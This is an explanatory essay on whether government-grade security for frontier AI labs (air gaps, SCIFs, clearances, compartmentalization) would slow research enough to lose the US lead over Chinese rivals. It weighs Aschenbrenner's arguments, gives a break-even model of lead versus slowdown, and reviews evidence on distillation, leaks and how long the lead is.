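# Does classified-grade security slow AI research enough to lose the lead it protects?

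## What classified-grade security is and how it slows research

Classified-grade security is the kind of protection governments use for top-secret work: isolated computer networks, secure rooms, vetted staff, and limits on what people may know and whom they may talk to. Some analysts want the companies that build the most advanced AI systems to adopt it, because a rival government would save years of work by stealing a finished system or the methods for building one. But the same measures slow down the people who work under them. If a project slows too much, rivals may catch up without stealing anything, and the project will have lost the lead that the security was meant to protect. How much does the security slow research, and how much delay can a project absorb before rivals catch up?

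A hardened project is a research project that works under classified-grade security. Whether that security slows the project enough to lose its lead depends partly on how long the lead is. The lead is the time a rival would need, at its present pace and without theft, to match what the project can do today.

### What there is to steal

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for government-grade protection of AI companies. He compared stealing the weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

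A company can keep a model's weights on guarded servers and ban them from laptops, and researchers can still run the model and experiment on it through those servers. If the model has customers, the weights also have to be in every data centre that serves them. Aschenbrenner wanted those data centres to have the same security as the ones where training happens.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI training more efficient or models more capable, are harder to secure. One example is a better way of cleaning training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A year of insights therefore had roughly the same effect as tripling computing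 power.

A training recipe can't be locked in a server room, because it exists as code, as a design document, as a thread in the company chat and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also very brief. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

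A company can guard a file by restricting machines, but to guard an idea it has to restrict people, including what they read and where they travel. Most of the burden of security comes from this difference, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, although thousands across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets when he wrote. If he is right, the harshest restrictions need to apply to only a few people.

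### The basic measures

An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. Data can still move in or out, but only by hand and under human control, according to the glossary of CISA (2020), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. To bring in a file that would take seconds to download, somebody has to check it, copy it to a disc and carry it in.

A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building accredited for handling top-secret material. The directive in *ICD 705 SCIFs*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), allows staff to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information only inside one. The limit on discussion hurts researchers because they can't take a problem home or talk it over at lunch.

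Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work requires. This requirement for admission to a compartment is called need-to-know, and being trustworthy isn't enough to meet it.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a clearance only makes someone eligible, and they must still show a need-to-know for the particular material. Companies can't clear their own staff. DCSA's *FAQs*, written for contractors by the agency that runs most US background investigations, also state that non-citizens are not eligible, though they may receive limited access in rare circumstances.

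### Four routes from security to delay

Security experts hardly dispute that the strictest measures take a lot of working time. The 20 experts RAND consulted generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it was a heavy burden, but they disagreed over whether the need justified the burden. RAND's study doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown, so it is better evidence for how the delays arise than for how long they last.

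**Isolation** delays whatever has to come in from outside. AI developers build on free software that outsiders maintain and keep changing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures against serious attackers that include freezing each package at a vetted version, reviewing every update, and, for the most sensitive work, taking the production systems off the internet. The experts rated poisoned software as a workable method even for unskilled attackers, so the review is needed. Datasets and bug fixes have to go through it too. A hardened project can hire more reviewers, but it still has to wait while they check.

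**Compartments** slow the exchange of information between colleagues. The RAND study describes a hypothetical researcher, Dr. Chen, who is choosing training data and needs to know how a colleague's training recipe behaves with different data mixtures. With no compartments, she sends a chat message and gets the whole recipe back. Under the strictest regime, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who lack clearance for the technical content, two researchers in the recipe's compartment draft a sanitized summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media.

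Dr. Chen gets an answer, but only to the question she thought to ask. A researcher who had read the recipe itself might have noticed something else in it. People in separate compartments miss combinations of ideas that neither side knows to look for, and they repeat each other's failures because they don't hear about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that keeping staff inside a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, where people often have to combine insights from several areas.

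**Restricted tools** make each task slower. Staff can use only approved software, and at the stricter levels of RAND's scale they can't use AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. An AI company, unlike a weapons laboratory, can run its own model inside its secure network. But an assistant that can read the whole codebase may expose one team's secrets to another, a risk the RAND study raises, so the company would have to confine each copy to one compartment, where it could read only what its user can.

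**Limits on outside contact** slow research more gradually. Staff who need approval to publish or travel hear less criticism of their work and pick up fewer ideas from elsewhere. Recruitment also shrinks, most obviously because of the citizenship rule, and eligible candidates have to wait for clearance. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported in 2026 that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Applicants to the intelligence agencies should expect 9 to 12 months, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

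Whether the wait is getting shorter depends on the measure. The congressional auditor GAO found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform, shows that investigations for the highest-risk posts fell from 157 days to 60, but this excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time spent on the decision. DCSA officials credit AI with cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even an instant investigation would leave 146 of the contractor's 243 days.

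The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from data covering roughly half the agencies, that about 80% of the workers whom agencies vet can start their jobs on a preliminary decision. However, early access to a top-secret compartment needs special approval. Some hires also still wait to start. CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

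### One failed training run, in two places

The following example is invented, including every figure in it.

A company is training a large model. After falling for weeks, the error rate shoots up one night and stays up. The cause is a bug in a free software library that makes the chips add some numbers wrongly when a document repeats the same line thousands of times.

In an ordinary company, the engineer on duty posts the graph in the company chat at nine in the morning. Someone from the data team replies that the run had just reached a batch of server logs, which are full of repeated lines. Someone else remembers a smaller model failing the same way in spring and suspects the library. An AI assistant searches the library's public records and finds that its maintainers fixed the bug on Tuesday. The engineer emails one of them, who confirms that the fix works on the company's type of chip.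 The next morning the run resumes from its last saved copy, with one working day lost.

In a hardened project, the engineer works in a SCIF and leaves their phone in a locker outside. The approved assistant can read the error logs but can't search the internet, and it takes a day to work out that the fault lies somewhere between the data and the arithmetic. The engineer then has to ask another compartment what was in the data, and a summary comes back after three days. A team in a third compartment met the same failure in spring but never hears of the problem, so the engineer's group spends three more days finding the bug through small test runs.

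The fix has been public since Tuesday, but it takes four days to download, scan and review it and carry it across the air gap. Staff may not email the maintainer, because the question would reveal which chips the project uses, and testing the fix without that help takes another two days. The project hired a specialist in this library over the summer, who is still waiting for a clearance.

The project therefore took 13 working days, compared with one at the ordinary company. In exchange for the extra twelve days, it exposed less to spies. A spy who had broken into the company's chat would have read about its data, chips and training troubles in one morning, while a spy in the engineer's compartment would have seen only one sanitized summary.

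### Slower researchers, slower projects

The engineer was thirteen times slower at fixing this bug, but the project's research as a whole did not slow that much. Any estimate of how much security slows research should account for this difference.

The slowdown, meaning the share of research speed lost to security, is the measure that matters. A 10% slowdown leaves research at 90% of its former pace. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that such a failure happens four times a year. If everyone stops and waits, the extra 48 working days stretch a 250-day year to 298, which leaves the project at 84% of its former pace, a 16% slowdown. Usually they wouldn't all wait, because the chips can run other experiments and the engineer can turn to another task. If only half the delay holds up work that the next model depends on, the slowdown is about 9%.

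Long computations further reduce the effect, because a training run that takes three months on a given set of chips takes just as long inside a SCIF, however long the code took to write. But a small delay can hold up many people if, for example, a hundred of them depend on a run that can't start until a file crosses the air gap. A four-day wait for that file then delays everyone. Two compartments can also work on the same problem without knowing it, which slows the project even though no individual researcher works more slowly. Asking staff how much time they lose to security would miss this duplication.

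All of these delays recur for as long as the security lasts, but moving a working project into a secure environment also causes a one-off transition delay. Staff must get clearances, and those who can't must hand over their work. The buildings may take even longer, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that constructing and accrediting isolated facilities for the strictest level can take years. A six-month transition delay shortens a lead by six months, whereas a recurring slowdown keeps shortening it.

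The transition cost and the ongoing cost also depend on different decisions. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that the government would sooner or later demand a crackdown, and that imposing extreme security without preparation would hurt research far more than tightening it step by step. This is a plausible argument about the transition cost. A company that starts early can keep the old site running while it builds the secure one and move over team by team, so it loses little research during the transition. Starting early doesn't remove the ongoing cost, because files still have to cross the air gap by hand after the move.

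## The argument over speed and theft, in numbers

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner replied to people who thought strict security would slow American AI companies too much. He compared two cases. In the first, strict security slows American research by 10% but keeps its secrets in. In the second, research runs at full speed and China copies everything immediately. He thought the choice was easy, because an edge that grows at 90% of full speed is better than no edge at all. Whether he was right depends on how long the lead is and how much strict security would slow research.

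### Aschenbrenner's case

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner looked ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. He estimated that the insights American companies would discover on the way there could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thought American limits on chip exports raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold. He also expected American companies to be years ahead by default because they had stopped publishing their methods, as long as nobody stole those methods.

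Some of his opponents accepted that secrets would leak but thought America could stay ahead by moving faster. He replied that China might build data centres faster and take fewer precautions, so a theft that only let it catch up could be enough for it to win. He also thought a developer with a lead of one or two years would have a reasonable margin to make very powerful AI safe, but would have none with a lead of one or two months. Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal the files.

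He favored tightening security early both to make the transition gentler and because protecting weights against theft by a state takes years of preparation. A government that waited until the systems were dangerous would have to choose between continuing, which would let China steal them, and pausing until the security was ready, which might lose the lead anyway.

The weak point is the 10% slowdown, for which Aschenbrenner gave no source or calculation. The measures he thought necessary against a determined state included air-gapped data centres, a SCIF for every researcher and sign-off from several people before any code runs, and these could easily slow research by more than 10%. The share of the lead lost also depends on how long the lead is. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, which is a tenth of a 12-month lead but 40% of a 3-month lead.

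### Why no company wants to go first

Aschenbrenner called the cost of security a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share by each following their own interest. A company pays the full price of its own security, while much of the benefit goes to the country.

Suppose a company is one month ahead of its closest American competitor. If it alone accepts a 10% slowdown from tighter security for a year, it loses 1.2 months and drops to second place. If both companies accept the slowdown, their order stays the same and the country loses 1.2 months against China. Tightening security alone may not protect the secrets either, because spies could find similar methods at a competitor with weaker security.

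Anthropic, a leading American AI company, cited this problem when it weakened a promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to protecting future models against theft by states. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the new version includes that standard, Security Level 4 (SL4) on RAND's five-level scale, only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that the new approach was "driven by a collective action problem" and argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down for safeguards that others skipped. It kept its existing protections.

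Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to drop key commitments if other developers didn't hold to similar ones. The company also has a commercial interest in this explanation, so the episode doesn't prove that SL4 would have made it lose its place. But a company did decline to go first, as we would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument.

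Even if the companies agreed to tighten security together, they would have trouble checking on each other. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, AI Lab Watch's review of the companies' published security plans, says that a company can't demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. Each company will therefore suspect the others of doing less than they agreed to. The review does allow for one private reward for a secure company, the chance of becoming the government's favourite partner.

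People who work on AI security doubt that this reward is enough. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in November 2024. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, without legal pressure and government help.

### The case for speed

Opponents of hardening can accept that theft would be harmful and still think that preventing it would slow research too much. One reason is that the lead may be short even without theft. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research supposes that AGI arrives soon and that the first company to build it is completely secure. The researcher still expects other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, to be less than a year behind. On that view, perfect security would protect a lead of only months,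 which rivals would close through their own research.

The lead may also rest on chips, which spies can't copy. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast AI 2027, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America is ahead mainly because it has more of them. He thinks better training methods make little difference to the race because each country's advances soon spread to the other, by theft or otherwise. If he is right, a thief gains less than Aschenbrenner feared. Alexander still wants secure data centres because he thinks they help America keep its lead in models.

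Security may also fail to prevent theft even after it has slowed research. In another poll that Dean reports, ten participants gave an average 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it chose its staff to avoid this. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, and one spy can't necessarily take everything. But RAND's own experts disagreed just as widely about SL5. Some thought much weaker measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

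Tighter security could even attract stronger attacks. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) counts better security as a likely benefit of merging Western AI developers into a single project, but warns that such a project might provoke China to attack earlier and harder. More bureaucracy and less competition could also slow the project down.

Speed can also protect a lead. Forethought points out that a developer that speeds up now gains a longer lead, which lets it slow down later, when more dangerous systems make caution more important. Anything stolen from a fast-moving leader also goes out of date sooner. This works only if the leader can slow down and secure itself in time, and AI Lab Watch's impression from conversations with security experts is that SL5 would take at least a couple of years to prepare.

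Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, raises the most direct objection. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), a post about his strategy paper with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, he argues that securing secrets against superpowers would "trade off heavily" with American competitiveness. Many researchers at American companies have family or backgrounds in rival countries, he writes, and many others would fail to get a clearance. He would rather secure AI projects against terrorists and insiders, which is much easier. He gives no figure for the trade-off, so his objection doesn't show that the loss would exceed Aschenbrenner's 10%.

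Kannegieter (2024) had made a similar objection in *AI Timelines and National Security* soon after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, warning that limits on foreign researchers could stifle innovation. His doubts about how fast AI would improve now look mistaken, but his warning doesn't depend on them.

AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander, Dean and two others published in April 2025, describes a smaller loss from tighter security. In it, the US government requires clearances for everyone who works on the leading company's models, and some staff lose their access or their jobs. This is "only somewhat costly" because AI already does most of the research. The clearance requirement also only partly works, since one spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps employees.

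This is a forecast in story form, so it can't settle how much security slows a company down. But it suggests the answer may change as AI takes over research, because a company that needs fewer people can vet them more strictly and lose less speed.

### How much slowdown a lead can absorb

A small model can show when each side would be right. It compares the average lead a project can expect after a fixed period with and without hardening. It needs six quantities, with times in months:

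- L is the lead at the start.
- p is the chance that a rival steals the secrets during the period if the project doesn't harden.
- q is the chance of theft if it does.
- d is the lead that remains after a theft.
- s is the slowdown from security.
- T is the length of the period.

The rival moves at the leader's unhardened pace. Without hardening or theft, the lead therefore stays at L. With hardening, the leader loses sT months of progress and the lead shrinks by the same amount. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the expected leads:

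Without hardening: (1 − p)L + pd

With hardening: (1 − q)(L − sT) + qd

Hardening leaves the larger expected lead when

(1 − q)sT < (p − q)(L − d).

The right-hand side is the benefit of hardening, which is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the months of lead a theft would take away. The left-hand side is the delay from hardening. It includes the lost months only if no theft happens, because the model assumes that the lead after a theft is d with or without hardening.

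Aschenbrenner's comparison is the extreme case in which theft is certain without hardening (p = 1), impossible with it (q = 0), and leaves none of the lead (d = 0). On these assumptions, hardening is the better choice whenever sT is less than L, so a 12-month lead would justify almost any slowdown lasting a year.

Less extreme values strengthen the opposing side's case. Let p = 0.8, q = 0, d = 1 and T = 12. For a project that starts with a 12-month lead and doesn't harden, the expected lead at the end of the year is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 months. Hardening therefore leaves a larger expected lead if it reduces the lead by less than 8.8 months, a slowdown of about 73%. For a project that starts with a 3-month lead, the expected lead without hardening is 1.4 months, so hardening helps only if it reduces the lead by less than 1.6 months, a slowdown of about 13%.

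If hardening still leaves a 40% chance of theft, both limits fall:

| Lead at the start | Largest worthwhile slowdown, q = 0 | Largest worthwhile slowdown, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 73% | 61% |
| 6 months | 33% | 28% |
| 3 months | 13% | 11% |

The result here depends far more on the size of the initial lead than on how reliable the security is. A 25% slowdown for a year sets a project back three months. A project that starts 12 months ahead still leads by nine months if nothing is stolen, far more than the 3.2 months it could expect without protection. A project that starts three months ahead ends the year level with its rival, even if nothing is stolen.

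Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown narrowly passes the test even for a 3-month lead. The project keeps 1.8 months if the security always works, or about 1.5 if q is 0.4, instead of an expected 1.4. So he could be wrong about the lead and still right about security, provided the slowdown is about 10%.

These results depend on a high risk of theft. In the workshop poll that Dean reports, 21 of 27 people, or 78%, agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's leading weights before 2030. This doesn't establish p = 0.8, because 78% is the share of people who agreed, not the probability of theft, and the question covered five years. If the chance of theft within one year is only 0.3 and hardening removes it, the tolerable slowdown falls to about 28% for a 12-month lead and 5% for a 3-month lead. Aschenbrenner's 10% would then exceed the limit for the shorter lead.

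The tolerable slowdown also depends on how much of the lead a theft would erase. If Alexander is right that chips account for most of the lead, a theft might shorten a 12-month lead to six months instead of one. With p back at 0.8, the tolerable slowdown is then 40% instead of 73%. A rival with fewer chips may also move more slowly than the model assumes. In AI 2027, China steals a leading AI model and still advances at only half the American pace, mainly because it has too little computing power. A leader slowed by 25% would still pull away from a rival moving at half the leader's original speed.

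### When slower staff means slower progress

The slowdown s applies to the whole project, and its researchers can lose more of their time than that. AI progress needs people's work and also needs computing power to run experiments. Economists often describe production with a formula that multiplies such inputs together. With equal weights it is

progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5.

If labour doubles and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by only about 41%. Lost productivity also has a less than proportional effect. If security makes researchers 30% less productive but doesn't change computing power, progress slows by about 16%, to 0.7^0.5, or about 0.84, of its previous pace.

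By the same formula, researchers' productivity would have to fall by about 25% to cause the 13% slowdown that a 3-month lead can absorb. A survey of how much time staff lose to security could therefore make hardening look more damaging than it is.

The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, though some informed guesses are close to it. AI Lab Watch estimates that AI able to make a company's employees ten times faster would only triple its progress, because limited computing power would hold it back. The formula gives a factor of 3.2. AI 2027 predicts an even tighter limit. In its scenario, a company gains the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, and its algorithmic progress only quadruples.

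Security can also reduce a project's useful computing power. If chips sit idle awaiting approvals, so that the project loses 30% of that power as well as 30% of its labour, progress slows by the full 30%. Restrictions on AI tools could matter more over time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that strict security will stop researchers from freely using the newest models in their work, and that this will slow research much more once the models are as good as the researchers.

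### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the one-time delay of moving to tighter security, which can change the answer. With p = 0.8 and q = 0, a project with a 12-month lead can lose up to 8.8 months in total before the security does more harm than good. If moving into secure facilities takes six of those months, 2.8 are left for the recurring slowdown, which allows a slowdown of about 23% over a year. A project with a 3-month lead would lose its whole lead to the same six-month delay.

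The protection also takes time to put in place. Dean expects even a top-priority government effort to need about 12 months to raise the security of weights from level 3 to level 5. During that time, the security work would already slow the project somewhat, while the risk of theft would still be closer to p than to q.

The possibility of repeated theft favours hardening. The model includes only one theft, but a spy who stays in place can pass on each new insight as it appears, so an unprotected leader can't rebuild its lead by working faster. A hardened project that fails to keep spies out is even worse off, because it keeps working more slowly than its rival after the theft. The model leaves out that further loss, so it slightly overstates the value of security that might fail.

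Rivals also learn from a leader's products. They can study a model's behavior or train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Securing the laboratory doesn't stop this while the company sells access to the model. If that access would let a rival close all but 3 months of a 12-month gap anyway, the project should judge its security by the slowdown it could tolerate with a 3-month lead.

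If AI speeds up its own research, both theft and delay do more damage to a lead. A stolen model could do research for the thief, so the rival would speed up after the theft. Aschenbrenner most feared a theft just before AI research became fully automated, because he thought it would wipe out any American lead. But a slowdown would also compound, since a delayed project would get its own AI researchers later. Full automation may come soon. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter which, according to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank, claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

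Theft can do harm even if the leader stays ahead. For example, terrorists who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and use the model. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* says security would slow research a lot, but still calls this a minimal sacrifice for a company whose technology could do extreme harm.

The same author expects security to slow safety research even more than other AI research, because most safety work involves experimenting on the newest models. This complicates Aschenbrenner's case, since he wanted a long lead partly to leave time for safety work. A project with classified-grade security might keep more months of its lead but get less safety work done in each one.

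A longer average lead can also be less useful. With the same 3-month lead, a 10% slowdown and security that always works, hardening leaves 1.8 months for certain. Going without it gives a 20% chance of keeping three months and an 80% chance of keeping one, for an average of 1.4 months. But a developer that needed at least two months for safety tests would have no chance of getting them with hardening, and a 20% chance without it.

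## How long the American AI lead is and what shortens it besides theft

The break-even calculation depended mostly on the length of the lead. By most measures of general ability, the best Chinese AI models in late 2026 were three to four months behind the best American ones. Those measures cover only released models, and American companies have better ones in-house. Rivals can also catch up in several ways without breaking into anything.

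### The lead in released models

Most measurements of the lead compare closed models, whose weights developers keep private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy for comparing the two countries. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire said it was likely both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model.

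One method converts a gap in test scores into months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best models overall by an average of 8 points, or four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, using the length of the tasks that models can complete.

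*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another method, counting the days between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matched its scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, close to the 90-day figure cited in the dispute over AI cryptography research. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

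Some estimates are much lower. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". K3's developer, Moonshot, claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones. McGuire disputed this, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

The estimates differ partly because the gap jumps with each release. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest lag at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. Yet *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, puts the narrowest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. A measurement on a single day may fall on a high or low that a yearly average would smooth out.

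The choice of tests matters as much. In the comparison on 17 tests, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. The lag also varies by skill. For hacking and other cybersecurity work, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag well above Epoch's general figure.

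A trend in one combined score can also mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on a popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust that projection. On 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A follower that improves faster than the leader did will reach the leader's present level in less time than that. By Mozilla's figures, closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, but task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At that pace, open models would reach the present level of closed ones in about 3.1 months, compared with the 4.4 months closed models took to cover the same gap.

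### The lead in unreleased models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's progress, including models it hadn't released. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published similar data in November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

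| Anthropic model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 (released in June 2026) | 169.9 |
| Internal model of August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (the best released model) | 179.4 |
| Internal model of September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Internal model of November 2026 | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic therefore had a better model than any it was selling in early December. Its internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 a month, so the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the best internal model equals about two months of progress.

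Adding this to the lead in released models would put America five to six months ahead. That is probably too high, because Chinese companies presumably also have better models in-house than they have released.

### Distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, says the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was sending them. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and credit it with "significantly shorter AI development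 timelines", but they don't say in their summary how much shorter.

According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

In the advisory's most striking case, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, less than seven weeks later. Moonshot can hardly have built the whole model in that time, so it presumably used the answers in the last stages of training. But the case shows how quickly a company can use a rival's newest product.

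The advisory is less convincing about DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both came out. DeepSeek could only have used it for later versions, so the list doesn't show how much the original R1 depended on copying.

Chinese officials don't accept that distillation is wrong in itself. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes talks in Chengdu in July, where American officials warned that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting against theft but made no firm commitment. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting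 intellectual property.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and neither gave a figure.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which show why developers with few chips like distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The researchers also warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting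 for others' breakthroughs.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also borrow from China by building products on Chinese open-weight models. A project with classified-grade security would have to vet such models before using them, while less secure competitors could start at once.

### Published research and departing staff

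Rivals can also learn from what researchers publish. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much this helps. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

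If those gains multiply, anyone who followed the public literature became about 44 times as efficient in six years, nearly doubling their efficiency each year. The test used about a ten-millionth of the computing power that large models need, so the gain at full scale may differ.

Leading companies now hold back much more. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The companies already keep their best methods to themselves, so a hardened project would gain little extra protection by banning publication.

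Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them, and someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without copying a file. Anthropic began in 2021 with a group of former OpenAI employees. Taking documents, by contrast, is a crime. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

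It is hard to say how many months such moves have saved Chinese companies, because a new employer has no reason to reveal what it learned. Compartmentalizing research would reduce the loss, since people who leave can pass on only what they knew, but an air gap would make no difference.

### Independent discovery and knowing what is possible

Companies that hide their methods from each other still improve at similar times. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. The loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

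Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. According to 机器之心, it was 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025, then 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for the internal model in November. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the timing is comparable. They may have found similar improvements separately, or former colleagues may have shared some of them. Both also use AI in their research, which could have sped up their work at the same time.

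The gap between companies was small before that too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability. The ten best, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress. Despite the secrecy, no company had kept a large advantage over its American competitors for long.

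Sometimes a rival only needs to know that an approach works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It kept the method secret, but anyone could see the results. OpenAI's later data show that o1 had the same pretraining loss as the older GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, so the gain came from a later stage of training.

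DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1 preview. It may have moved that quickly partly because it knew from o1 which direction to pursue, and partly because of its own research. The American agencies would also cite distillation, and nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each of the three contributed.

Anthropic may have helped its rivals by disclosing how much computation its models needed. 机器之心 reports that around the time Kaplan's article came out, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the best, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A Chinese company with few chips now knows that it can match those models without a larger training run, though it still has to find the methods.

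### Why algorithmic progress raises the stakes

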